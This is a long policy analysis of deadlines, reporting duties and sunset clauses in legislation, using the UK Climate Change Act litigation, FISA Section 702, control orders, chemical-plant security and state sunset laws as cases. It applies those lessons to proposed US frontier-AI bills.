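Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan (2018), in *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act*, explain that setting budgets so far ahead protects them from short-term politics, because members of Parliament worry less about the immediate effect on their voters. They also point out that the committee's report and the government's reply have fixed dates but the government's own plan does not, and that ministers had been slow to produce one for the fifth budget. They wanted Parliament to close this loophole by adding a deadline.

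Ministers also have some control over the other dates and figures. According to the list of sections in the *Climate Change Act 2008*, they can carry amounts from one budget period to another and alter a budget after consultation. They can also postpone their reply to the committee, and did so on 3 September 2025 through UK Parliament's *Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period) Order* (2025), under a procedure that needs no vote unless a member objects. The reply appeared on 29 October, two weeks after the usual date.

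### The strategy that left out the numbers

The sixth carbon budget covers 2033 to 2037 and requires net emissions 78% below the 1990 level. It took effect in June 2021, and that October the government published its Net Zero Strategy as the report that section 14 requires. Friends of the Earth, the legal charity ClientEarth and the campaign group Good Law Project took the government to court.

Officials had estimated that the policies whose effects they could measure would deliver 95% of the cuts the budget required, and they were relying on other policies for the remaining 5%. The department had worked out how much each measurable policy would contribute, but the minister who approved the strategy never received those figures, according to the court's summary of the High Court's judgment in *Friends of the Earth Limited v Secretary of State for Business* (2022). Nor did officials tell him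 which policies would fill the gap. The strategy omitted the same information, so Parliament did not know there was a gap.

The case depended on the wording of sections 13 and 14 of the Act. Section 13 requires the minister to prepare policies that he "considers will enable" the government to meet the carbon budgets. Mr Justice Holgate reasoned that a minister cannot sensibly reach that view about a numerical target without knowing what each main policy will contribute. Section 14 requires a report "setting out" the policies "for meeting" the budgets. The government's lawyers argued that the report only had to tell Parliament what the policies were. Holgate ruled that it also had to explain, with figures, how they would meet the target.

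The campaigners lost one important argument, that ministers had to show with numbers that their policies would achieve the whole target. Holgate accepted that a minister could rely on judgement for part of the target. He ordered a new report by the end of March 2023 and refused permission to appeal. The government then dropped its attempt to challenge the ruling, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *R (oao Friends of the Earth) v. Secretary of State for Business*.

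American judges have usually let Congress decide whether a report is good enough, as in the 1988 case about offshore oil leasing. Holgate thought that a section 14 report serves councils, businesses and the public as well as Parliament, because they need it to judge whether the government's plans are adequate. On that view, campaigners have as much interest in a proper report as members of Parliament do.

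The ruling changed how officials worked. In early 2023 they asked departments to rate their confidence in each policy, describe the obstacles and explain how they would fix any that were off track. They also told departments to prefer policies with measurable effects, because relying on other policies carried "increased legal risk".

### A lawful report on an unlawful decision

The government published the Carbon Budget Delivery Plan on 31 March 2023, the court's deadline. The plan estimated the contribution of each measurable policy and put the total at 97% of the cuts needed for the sixth budget. The same three groups sued again and won again in May 2024.

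The second case, *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Energy Security* (2024), concerned the advice that officials had given Grant Shapps, then the energy secretary. They told him that the 97% figure relied on "the package of proposals and Policies being delivered in full". In the High Court, Mr Justice Sheldon took this to mean that every policy would achieve everything officials expected of it. The government's barrister accepted that this would not happen. The judge therefore found the decision irrational, which in English law can mean that the evidence did not support the reasoning.

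Shapps had already seen evidence that some policies might fall short. A chart in his first briefing showed that officials had medium or better confidence in only just over half of the required savings, and low or very low confidence in the rest. The budget required savings of 993 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale, beyond what existing policies would achieve. If the savings in the 97% package were split evenly between the two groups, and the doubtful half delivered three-quarters of what officials had assumed, the UK would miss the target by about 150 million tonnes, or 15% of the required savings.

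Sheldon also found a simpler error. The Act says the policies, taken as a whole, "must" contribute to sustainable development, but the plan said only that their contribution was "likely to be positive".

Although the decision was unlawful, Sheldon held that the published report to Parliament was lawful, because it contained the figures and explanations that Holgate had asked for. He did not think section 14 required ministers to publish the risks to each policy. The plan only summarised the risks in each sector, although knowing how likely a policy is to work is at least as useful as knowing its expected effect.

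Ministers played down the defeat, saying in a written answer (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero*) that the plan "remains Government policy" and that the judgment did not criticise the policies themselves. This was correct, and it shows how little the ruling required ministers to change. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* reports that they had until May 2025 to publish another plan. In March 2025 the Labour government elected the previous July obtained an extension from the court to October 2025, according to ClientEarth.

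The UK government published its *Carbon Budget and Growth Delivery Plan* on 29 October 2025, four years after the original strategy. It runs to 238 pages, with a separate technical annex. Labour had already announced most of the plan's policies or inherited them from the Conservatives, according to Newswav's *Government doubles down on green ambition*.

### What a court can order

The High Court heard both cases as judicial review, in which judges check whether a public body has acted lawfully. They ask whether the minister did what the statute requires, considered everything it requires him to consider and reasoned from the evidence. They don't decide whether other policies would have been better. Sheldon applied only a "low intensity" of review, because Shapps had to predict economic, technical and social changes up to 14 years ahead, and judges have no expertise in such predictions. He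 thought the proper place to examine the policies was Parliament, with the committee's help.

Ministers must reply to the committee's yearly report, but in 2023 the Court of Appeal held that the energy secretary has no duty to take the committee's advice into account when preparing policies under section 13. Parliament had chosen not to impose such a duty.

A court can therefore declare a plan unlawful and order a lawful one by a set date, but it can't order ministers to insulate more homes. In 2022 the campaigners did not ask the judge to cancel the Net Zero Strategy, presumably because they preferred a flawed plan to none. Ministers can comply with such an order by adopting stronger policies or by describing the existing ones more carefully. In November 2022 officials warned that the measurable share of the required savings might slip from 95% towards 85%, yet the plan four months later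 put it at 97%. New policies, better estimates or both could explain the difference.

The Act also requires the energy secretary to keep emissions within each budget, which looks like a duty to achieve a result. UK emissions were well within the first two budgets and on track for the third when Holgate ruled, so campaigners have not had a missed budget to sue over. If the government does miss one, a court could hardly undo the emissions, and the Act requires only a report on how to compensate for the excess.

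The lawsuits were still useful despite these limits. Without the lawsuits, ministers would probably never have published an estimate for each policy, and the courts set deadlines, which section 14 does not.

### The plan for a hotter climate

The Act has a separate cycle for adaptation, meaning preparation for floods, heat and other effects of climate change. Every five years the government must assess the risks, and section 58 then requires a programme that sets out the government's objectives, its policies for meeting them and the timescales for introducing those policies. The government published the third programme in July 2023, and in March 2024 the Climate Change Committee concluded that it "falls far short of what is needed" and had no measurable goals for any sector.

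Friends of the Earth challenged the programme together with two people affected by climate risks. The council demolished Kevin Jordan's home in the Norfolk village of Hemsby after a storm worsened coastal erosion. Doug Paulley, a wheelchair user with long-term health conditions, lives in a care home whose communal rooms have no air conditioning, so he cannot socialise there in very hot weather. The claimants argued that an objective has to be specific and measurable. The programme's goal for places like Hemsby was to "improve the nation's resilience" to flooding and coastal erosion, and no one could show that the government had missed such a goal.

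The High Court dismissed the challenge in October 2024 in *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Environment* (2024). Mr Justice Chamberlain reasoned that someone trying to avoid heart disease might aim to run five kilometres in under 25 minutes or simply to get fitter, and that both are objectives in ordinary English. He contrasted section 58 with the emissions target, which he called "a single, precisely quantified benchmark". Adaptation had no such benchmark, partly because the risks differ so much from place to place. If the objectives were too weak, he said, the committee could say so and the minister would have to answer to Parliament.

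Chamberlain's reading of the word "objectives" is hard to fault, but his answer to weak objectives is less reassuring, because the committee had already criticised them and the programme did not change. In an earlier case, another judge had treated the committee's criticism as proof that the Act was "working as Parliament intended". The claimants in Chamberlain's case applied to the European Court of Human Rights in July 2025, according to Climate Litigation Database's *R(Friends of the Earth Ltd, Mr Kevin Jordan and Mr Doug Paulley)*.

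Most duties to report on AI resemble the duty to produce an adaptation programme. A judge can add up tonnes of carbon dioxide and see that policies cutting 95 tonnes miss a target of 100. But there is no agreed unit for the risk that frontier AI will help someone make a pathogen, and nobody can say how much of that risk a testing rule removes. A minister required to set objectives for reducing the risk could lawfully promise to "strengthen resilience". The copyright report had the same weakness, because the law required proposals but set no result for them to achieve.

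A legislature could instead set a target for something countable, such as the share of frontier models that an outside body tests before release. Courts could enforce a reporting duty tied to that figure much as they enforced section 14. But ministers could reach 100% with undemanding tests, whereas every tonne of carbon dioxide has the same warming effect.

### Did the Act change policy?

Fankhauser and colleagues interviewed 33 officials, politicians, business representatives and policy experts about the Act's first decade. Most credited it with a large part of the change in electricity generation, where the low-carbon share rose from 20% in 2008 to 45% in 2016. Some partly credited EU renewable energy law. The Act's effect on total emissions is harder to establish, because they were falling long before 2008 as power stations switched from coal to gas and heavy industry shrank.

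The clearest example of the Act constraining a government came in 2011. The Treasury led opposition within the government to the fourth carbon budget, and the chancellor, George Osborne, told his party that Britain would not save the planet by "putting our country out of business". The government still adopted the budget that the committee had recommended. One former civil servant said that officials could tell reluctant new ministers that the targets were the law.

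Other interviewees described a growing gap between targets and policies. One said that the government supported the Act but had "got rid of almost all the policies designed to implement it". In 2018 the UK was not on track to meet its fourth or fifth carbon budgets. Many interviewees had worked on climate policy and might be inclined to think the Act mattered, and one of the researchers, Fankhauser, had sat on the committee. This makes the interviewees' criticisms more persuasive than their praise.

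The same team later published two journal articles. *The impact of strategic climate legislation* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) found that most interviewees thought the Act had changed the institutions and procedures of climate policy, but that they disagreed on whether it prevented backsliding. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* found that politicians used the committee's information to hold the government to account, and that ministers rarely used the committee to justify decisions they had already made. *Impacts of climate framework laws* (2024), based on interviews with 73 experts in Germany, Ireland and New Zealand, also found benefits from similar laws.

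Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, studied the government's written replies to the committee rather than interviews, which record what people believe about influence. They matched the 700 recommendations in the committee's progress reports from 2009 to 2020 with the government's replies and classed each reply as accepting, rejecting or non-committal. The results in the table come from a summary, CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025).

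| Subject | Recommendations answered | Accepted | Rejected | Non-committal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | 484 | 22% | 47% | 31% |
| Adaptation | 108 | 27% | 49% | 24% |

The government did not answer the other 108 recommendations, despite its duty to reply, and it accepted almost none in full. The duty therefore produced mostly refusals and evasions, but it still made the government put its refusals in writing every year, and critics could use them.

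Written acceptance is an imperfect measure of influence. Dudley and colleagues did not check whether the government carried out the recommendations it accepted, and ministers sometimes adopt an idea years after rejecting it. The study's results suggest that repeating a recommendation helps, at least on adaptation, where the government was nearly five times as likely to accept a repeated recommendation as a new one. The government may also have changed its mind for other reasons.

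The government was less likely to accept advice on emissions from buildings or advice that contained targets, such as a quantity or a delivery date. If the committee leaves out targets, ministers will agree more often, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether ministers have kept their word.

### Proposals to repeal the Act

The Act passed amid a political consensus and helped to preserve it for more than a decade. In 2018 even the sceptics among Fankhauser's interviewees thought that only about 25 members of Parliament would vote against it. The following year a Conservative government raised the target to net zero. But in October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, said the party would repeal the Act if it won a majority at the next general election. *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025) disputes her reasons. Reform UK, led by Nigel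 Farage, has also become a major force while campaigning against net-zero policies (Carbon Brief, *Factcheck*, 2026).

Both parties are in opposition, so the pledge has no immediate effect on the law. It may still weaken the Act, because a company deciding whether to build a heat pump factory has to consider what the next government will do. The lawsuits may also have given opponents of the Act a reason to repeal it rather than neglect it. Ministers who disliked the targets could once have published a vague plan and done little else, but after 2022 they could expect to defend such a plan in court. A new Parliament could remove the targets, the committee and the grounds for suing with a single Act.

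## Surveillance powers, security programmes and state agencies that expire unless renewed

Opponents of the Climate Change Act need a majority in Parliament to repeal it. If the Act had a sunset clause, they could end it just by preventing a renewal vote. A sunset clause therefore changes which side benefits when legislators are divided or too busy to act.

### Who gains when nothing happens

Suppose a bill has to pass a committee and a full vote in each of two chambers, and a law requiring AI developers to test their models is popular enough that its supporters would win 80% of the time at each of these four stages. If the law has no end date, opponents have to win all four stages to repeal it, which they would manage about once in 600 attempts. If it has an end date, supporters have to win all four to keep it, which they would manage only 41% of the time. These numbers are invented, and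 the real stages are not independent, because a bill that does well in one chamber tends to do well in the other. Supporters can also add a renewal to a budget bill that has to pass. Even so, a popular law is clearly less safe with an end date.

The effect of an expiry date also depends on who wants the law. Ministers who use a power will ask legislators to renew it, and legislators can demand changes in return. Few ministers will push to renew a testing duty that costs developers money and gives officials more to enforce. On this reasoning, legislators should put expiry dates on government powers but not on safeguards.

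The American record since 2023 only partly fits this reasoning. Congress let a major surveillance power expire against the president's wishes. It also let two safeguards lapse, although the affected companies wanted to keep them.

### Section 702 and its renewals

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, let US agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Agencies normally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target works for a foreign power. Under section 702, a special court instead approved the agencies' general procedures once a year. Agencies also collected messages that Americans exchanged with these foreigners, and the FBI could usually search for a particular American's messages without a warrant.

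| Date of law | New end date | Changes to section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | 31 December 2012 | Created the power, with yearly court approval |
| December 2012 | 31 December 2017 | None |
| January 2018 | 31 December 2023 | Court-approved rules for searching the data, and a court order before the FBI read results about Americans in some criminal investigations |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Approval by a supervisor or lawyer before the FBI searched for an American, a ban on most searches purely for evidence of crime, and a wider range of companies that had to cooperate |
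| 18 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | None |
| 30 April 2026 | 12 June 2026 | None |

Congress also passed two stopgaps, in December 2017 and December 2023, that changed nothing but the date.

The 2012 renewal received the least scrutiny. The Senate voted down an amendment that would have required the agencies to report on how the law affected Americans' privacy. Six months later, the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents that revealed far more about the surveillance than most members of Congress had known.

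The 2018 reform had little effect, because the FBI had obtained none of the new court orders by the time the law next came up for renewal. The 2024 reforms went further. Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who counted 56 of them and said there had since been no evidence of intentional abuse. The magazine doubted that outsiders would hear of any, because President Trump had gutted the independent privacy board in January 2025. The 2024 law also widened the surveillance, so a renewal can expand a power as well as restrict it. An amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

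### The 2026 expiry

In 2024, conservative Republicans had insisted on a two-year renewal instead of five, so the debate returned in April 2026. The administration wanted another 18 months with no reforms, according to CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*, but members of both parties objected and Congress passed a ten-day extension. The House then approved a three-year renewal with an unrelated ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency. Schmad (2026) reported for Fox News that Senate majority leader John Thune had warned the ban would make the bill "dead on arrival". Congress moved the expiry date again, to 12 June.

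In the weeks before Section 702 was due to expire, members of Congress seemed to be moving towards a three-year extension with moderate reforms but no warrant requirement, according to Michigan Public (2026). Then Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the power while Pulte was in line to oversee it. A week before the deadline, a procedural vote failed in the Senate, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass a short extension, and members left town for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Section 702 expired the next day, for the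 first time since 2008, according to the privacy group EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

Surveillance continued after Section 702 ended. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the 2008 law lets any order issued before the end date run until it expires. The court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March 2026. Companies must still comply, and they remain protected from lawsuits. The agencies' real deadline is therefore 17 March 2027, nine months after the law ended. After that, they will generally need an individual order for each target unless Congress acts.

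The delay makes an accidental lapse much less dangerous, but it also removes most of the pressure to settle the dispute by the end date. Congress also may not control what replaces the power. In June two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to prepare, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. A president who relied on such an order would have more freedom than under the expired law, which required yearly court review.

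By late November Congress had still not renewed section 702. Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress arrived in January, according to Sledge (2026), *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform. The end date gave Wyden and the other critics this opportunity, because they would have needed a majority to change a permanent law.

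An expiry date did help change an older surveillance power. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI obtain business records, and the National Security Agency used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. After Snowden revealed this, critics in Congress refused to renew the provision unchanged. It lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress restored it in a law that ended the bulk collection. The deadline was not the only pressure, since a court had ruled the collection unlawful a few weeks earlier. Section 215 expired again in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal, and Congress has not restored it.

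### Yearly votes on British control orders

British governments usually have a majority in the Commons, so they rarely lose a renewal vote. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 within days of the Birmingham pub bombings, with a six-month limit. It kept renewing or re-enacting the Act until a permanent law replaced it 26 years later.

The Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 let the home secretary impose "control orders" on terrorism suspects who had not been charged. An order could include a long curfew, an electronic tag and limits on whom the person could meet. The Lords and Commons argued over the bill for more than 30 hours without a break. Conservatives wanted the law to expire within months so that Parliament could write a better one. The government offered a yearly renewal vote instead, and the Lords gave way. Peers later made a similar concession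 on AI and copyright, accepting a report in place of a rule.

Parliament approved all six renewals, from 2006 to 2011. Members had a report from the independent reviewer of terrorism laws before each vote, but the debates were short and members could only accept or reject the renewal order. A member who thought that 18-hour curfews were too harsh could object only by voting to end every control order, which might have freed someone dangerous.

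Courts did more to change the system. In 2007 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that an 18-hour curfew unlawfully deprived suspects of their liberty, and in 2009 it ruled that suspects had to know enough about the case against them to answer it. The coalition government that took office in 2010 reviewed control orders and replaced them with somewhat milder measures at the end of 2011. The powers to impose those measures need renewal every five years.

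### An end date that produced a new law

A second British law, the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act, had a fixed end date that ministers could not extend with a yearly order. In April 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where. Ministers feared losing this evidence, so they put the Act through Parliament in four days that July. Labour and the Liberal Democrats agreed to the fast timetable on condition that the Act expired on 31 December 2016.

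The Act also required the independent reviewer, then the barrister David Anderson, to examine the law on surveillance. His report of June 2015, *A Question of Trust*, made 124 recommendations, including that Parliament pass a single new law and that judges approve warrants. Ministers published a draft bill that November, and three parliamentary committees examined it. The Investigatory Powers Act became law on 29 November 2016, a month before the old Act expired.

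The new law required a judge as well as the minister to approve warrants, which was weaker than Anderson's proposal but a real change. Among other new powers, it let the state make internet companies keep a record of the services each customer connects to. Snowden's leaks and several court cases had already created strong pressure for a new law, and the government might have passed one even without the expiry date. But to keep the expiring powers, the government had to bring a full bill to Parliament before 2017, and members could amend it line by line. It had two and a half years to prepare the bill and an independent report to work from.

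### The end of chemical-plant inspections

In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security set up a programme to stop terrorists from attacking or stealing from plants that hold dangerous chemicals. High-risk plants had to meet security standards, admit inspectors and have their staff checked against the government's terrorist watchlist. Congress extended the programme four times, most recently in July 2020.

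In July 2023 the House passed another extension. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a fast-track vote in the Senate shortly before the summer recess, according to the trade magazine Bulk Transporter, and the authority lapsed. The chemical industry supported the rules it had to follow. In Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*, a spokesman for the industry's main association called it "certainly not the type of program that you want to see expire".

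The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, cancelled inspections at once and closed the portal for vetting staff. Companies could continue their own security measures, as the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* noted, but they could not search the watchlist themselves. Four months later, CISA estimated that plants had decided on access for about 36,000 people without this check. Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals* reported that after six months the agency put the figure at 54,000 and had missed more than 900 inspections. Inspectors normally found a security gap in more than a third of inspections, so CISA estimated that at least 300 plants had an undetected gap.

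CISA also thought it would probably have identified a suspected terrorist during the first four months of the lapse. The missed inspections are a better measure of what was lost. The missed identification is less certain because CISA's checks had found a little over ten people with possible ties to terrorism since they began in late 2015, or roughly one every eight or nine months.

Congress has not revived the programme. GAO's *Chemical Security* reported in September 2026 that CISA had discontinued it and that plants were responsible for their own security. GAO recommended that the department find another way to vet staff, and CISA was considering whether its existing powers allowed this. The number of CISA staff working on the chemical sector had fallen from 214 to 52 in a year, so if Congress renewed the authority, the agency would first have to rebuild the workforce that enforced it.

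### The cybersecurity law that lapsed twice

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies that share information about cyberattacks with each other or the government added protection from lawsuits, antitrust claims and public-records requests. Congress set the act to expire after ten years. Legislators wanted the end date to prompt a debate on those protections and on privacy, according to *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

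The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired at the end of September 2025, as the government shut down over its budget. Its protections for companies that share data lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress restored them each time through a funding bill. The February law applied retroactively from the original end date, so companies that had shared data in the gap regained their protection, according to the lawyer Brown's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

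Information kept moving during the longer gap, partly because the Department of Homeland Security kept its sharing platform online. CNAS reports that lawyers joined more discussions before companies shared information, and that the security chief of a health-industry group saw less willingness to share with the government. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share this data, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change", but thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from joining. These accounts are compatible, and the damage seems modest so far. CNAS wants a permanent law, so it has a reason to emphasise the harm.

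The dispute over renewal has little to do with how the act has worked. Inspectors general have not found recent cases of companies or agencies sharing personal information in breach of the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Rand Paul, who by then chaired the Senate committee responsible, would support a long renewal only if it also restricted officials' contacts with social media companies about users' posts. Bills to renew the act for ten years have bipartisan support, and the administration wants a straightforward extension.

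Experts proposed useful changes, such as new definitions for attacks on AI models, which the act does not mention. Daniel wants a medium-term renewal to give Congress time for them. But the lapses and the argument over speech took up time that legislators might have spent on them. CNAS concludes that the end date brought "no productive reform and repeated lapses". The record supports this, although the act has been through only one full cycle.

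Congress has since moved the end date to 11 December 2026. According to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026), the House version of the 2027 defence bill would renew the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. The table compares the three American laws as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Out of force | What stopped | Position now |
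|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical-plant security programme | Since July 2023 | Inspections, required security measures and watchlist checks | Discontinued |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Six weeks in 2025, three days in 2026 | Legal protection for sharing, later restored retroactively | In force until 11 December 2026 |
| Section 702 | Since 12 June 2026 | New yearly approvals by the court | Existing orders run until 17 March 2027 |

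The surveillance power has been out of force for almost six months with little practical effect because Congress planned for its expiry. The law creating the chemical programme included no such plan, so inspections stopped within days.

A president can also put end dates on safeguards without Congress. In April 2025 Trump ordered several agencies to add expiry dates to their energy regulations, with extensions of up to five years at a time, so a regulation lapses if officials do nothing. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission gave a range of its rules an end date of 5 December 2026, then withdrew part of that plan. In November it sent the White House another rule, which Chemical Facility Security News suspected would extend some of the dates (*FERC Sends 'Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting' Final Rule to OMB*, 2026).

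### State agencies with end dates

The largest experiment with sunset clauses applied them to whole state agencies. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the citizens' group Common Cause, and 35 other states followed within about five years. Under a typical law, a state board or department closes on a set date unless the legislature continues it. Before that date, staff study whether the public still needs it. Supporters expected this to remove useless agencies, especially occupational licensing boards, which often protect existing practitioners from competition.

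Texas has one of the most thorough systems. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews most agencies about every 12 years.

1. The agency writes an evaluation of itself.
2. The commission's staff spend several months examining it and publish recommendations.
3. The commission hears from the public and votes on what to propose.
4. The legislature considers a bill to continue the agency, usually with changes.
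5. If no bill passes, the agency has a year to wind up its affairs.

Since 1977 Texas has abolished about 40 agencies and moved the work of about 50 more into other bodies. Many of the abolished agencies were small, such as the Pink Bollworm Commission, which dealt with a cotton pest. The changes to agencies that survived are probably more important, because the legislature has adopted around 80% of the Sunset Advisory Commission's recommendations since 2001, by that commission's own count. The commission also estimates that its reviews have brought the state roughly $1 billion since the early 1980s, more than ten dollars for every dollar it has spent. It has an interest in a high figure, and legislators might have made some of the money-saving changes anyway.

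The end dates have also given Texas politicians something to bargain with. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a bill to keep the Texas Medical Board open, to force a special session on other subjects, including which toilets transgender people could use. The legislature returned that summer and extended the board, but the toilet bill failed. In 2019 legislators could not agree on a plan to merge the plumbing board into another agency, so the board was due to close. As with TikTok, an executive who disliked the automatic consequence suspended it. Governor Greg Abbott used emergency powers to keep the board open, citing the need for plumbers after Hurricane Harvey in 2017. Legislators continued the board in 2021.

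Other states gained less from their reviews. By a widely repeated estimate, Colorado's first round cost more than $200,000 and abolished a few boards with combined budgets of less than $10,000. Richard Kearney's survey of the states, published in 1990, found that about a dozen had already repealed or suspended their sunset laws. Legislators complained that the reviews took a lot of staff time and closed few agencies. Members of the public seldom took part, while the regulated professions lobbied hard to save their boards.

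Licensing boards were supposed to be the easiest target for sunset review. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons searched four decades of records for a 2015 article and found only eight cases in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. An occupation that benefits from its licence will send people to every hearing, but consumers who pay slightly more for a haircut won't attend, even though a sunset review gives both groups the same opportunity to speak.

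### What researchers disagree about

Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) is the best-known case for temporary laws. It combines a history of such laws in the US with an analysis of bargaining in Congress. Gersen argued that legislators often know little about a new risk, so they do better to decide in stages and use what they learn in between. An end date also moves some power from the executive to Congress, because officials who want to keep a programme have to come back and justify it. The contest over Pulte fits this prediction, although Congress used its power in a dispute over an appointment.

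In articles published in 2006 and 2011, Rebecca Kysar drew on tax law to reach a much less favourable view of temporary laws. Congress passed a tax credit for company research in 1981 as a temporary measure, then extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Each extension gave companies a reason to hire lobbyists and donate to campaigns, and gave legislators a reason to keep the extensions short. Short extensions also made the credit look cheap, because official estimates counted only the years already in law. Kysar therefore thinks that legislators should normally pass lasting laws. She argues from incentives and particular tax provisions rather than a statistical comparison. Her argument is strongest where an organised group gains a lot of money from renewal, which nobody does from a law on control orders.

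Gersen and Kysar both ask what happens after a temporary law passes. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel studied whether a sunset clause helps a bill pass, using bills from the 2007–2008 Congress. They found that bills with a sunset clause were more likely to pass, after trying to correct for the fact that sponsors add such clauses to particular kinds of bill. A member who would reject a permanent law may accept a trial. This is an advantage if the law lapses when the trial fails. If renewal is close to automatic, as with control orders, the end date mainly helps a government win votes for a power that is permanent in practice.

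John Ip's *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013) examined this risk in the powers that legislatures passed after the attacks of 2001. It found that end dates had a mixed record and often did not lead to the careful reconsideration their supporters had promised. In 2003 and 2004, for example, Britain's Parliament renewed the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The policy ended after judges ruled in December 2004 that it breached human rights.

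Sofia Ranchordás and Antonios Kouroutakis are more hopeful. In a 2014 book comparing several countries, Ranchordás argues that temporary and experimental laws suit fast-changing technologies, provided somebody gathers evidence during the trial and legislators then use it. Kouroutakis, in a 2017 history of sunset clauses in Britain, stresses that they help divided parliaments agree and keep some control over ministers in an emergency. Ip would probably accept both arguments in principle. He differs mainly in thinking that legislatures meet the conditions less often.

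Counting renewals cannot show whether expiry dates lead legislatures to scrutinise these powers, because a legislature may renew a power after studying the evidence and finding it useful, or because nobody wants the blame for an attack that follows its expiry. Changes to the text are better evidence of scrutiny, but the 2018 reform of section 702 changed the text and left the FBI's practice almost untouched. A legislature can also review a law carefully, find that it works and renew it unchanged. The information available before the vote matters too. In 2012 senators renewed section 702 after rejecting a request for more information, while the members of Parliament who replaced the British data law in 2016 had Anderson's report and a draft bill that three committees had examined.

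Refusals to renew are easier to interpret, but they are rare. Canada's anti-terrorism law of 2001 let police arrest people to prevent an attack and let judges compel witnesses to testify at special hearings. Both powers would end after five years unless Parliament extended them. In February 2007, the opposition parties together defeated the minority Conservative government's proposal for a three-year extension, by 159 votes to 124. Police had hardly used the powers by then. Parliament restored them in 2013, when the Conservatives had a majority, with another five-year limit.

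## Dates and reviews in current proposals for frontier AI

Congress, several US states and British politicians all worked on rules for frontier AI in 2026. Like older laws, their texts include short deadlines for writing rules, yearly reports and, in one draft, an end date. Few of these dates have arrived, because most of the texts are still proposals.

### Three federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a long discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They published the draft in early June 2026 and introduced its core as a bill on 23 July. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* called the seven-week interval "fast for Congress on anything".

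The July bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and give that official 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). One set covers minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, in which developers explain how they manage dangerous capabilities. Another covers the licensing of independent verification organisations, which would check developers' work. The bill would also let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Trahan later revised the bill, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

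The record of US agencies suggests that 180 days is far too short. If the July bill became law on 1 July 2027, its rules would be due that December. At agencies' usual pace of 500 to 600 days, the rules would appear between November 2028 and February 2029, even if officials published their proposals the day the bill became law. Late licensing rules would also delay the outside checkers, much as missing national authorities delayed assessors in the EU.

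Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer reports that it would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Of the three proposals, this one comes closest to having an automatic consequence, because a model could not be released until the regulator decided. Developers would therefore press for quick decisions, and would probably ask Congress to treat a late decision as approval, as some permit laws do.

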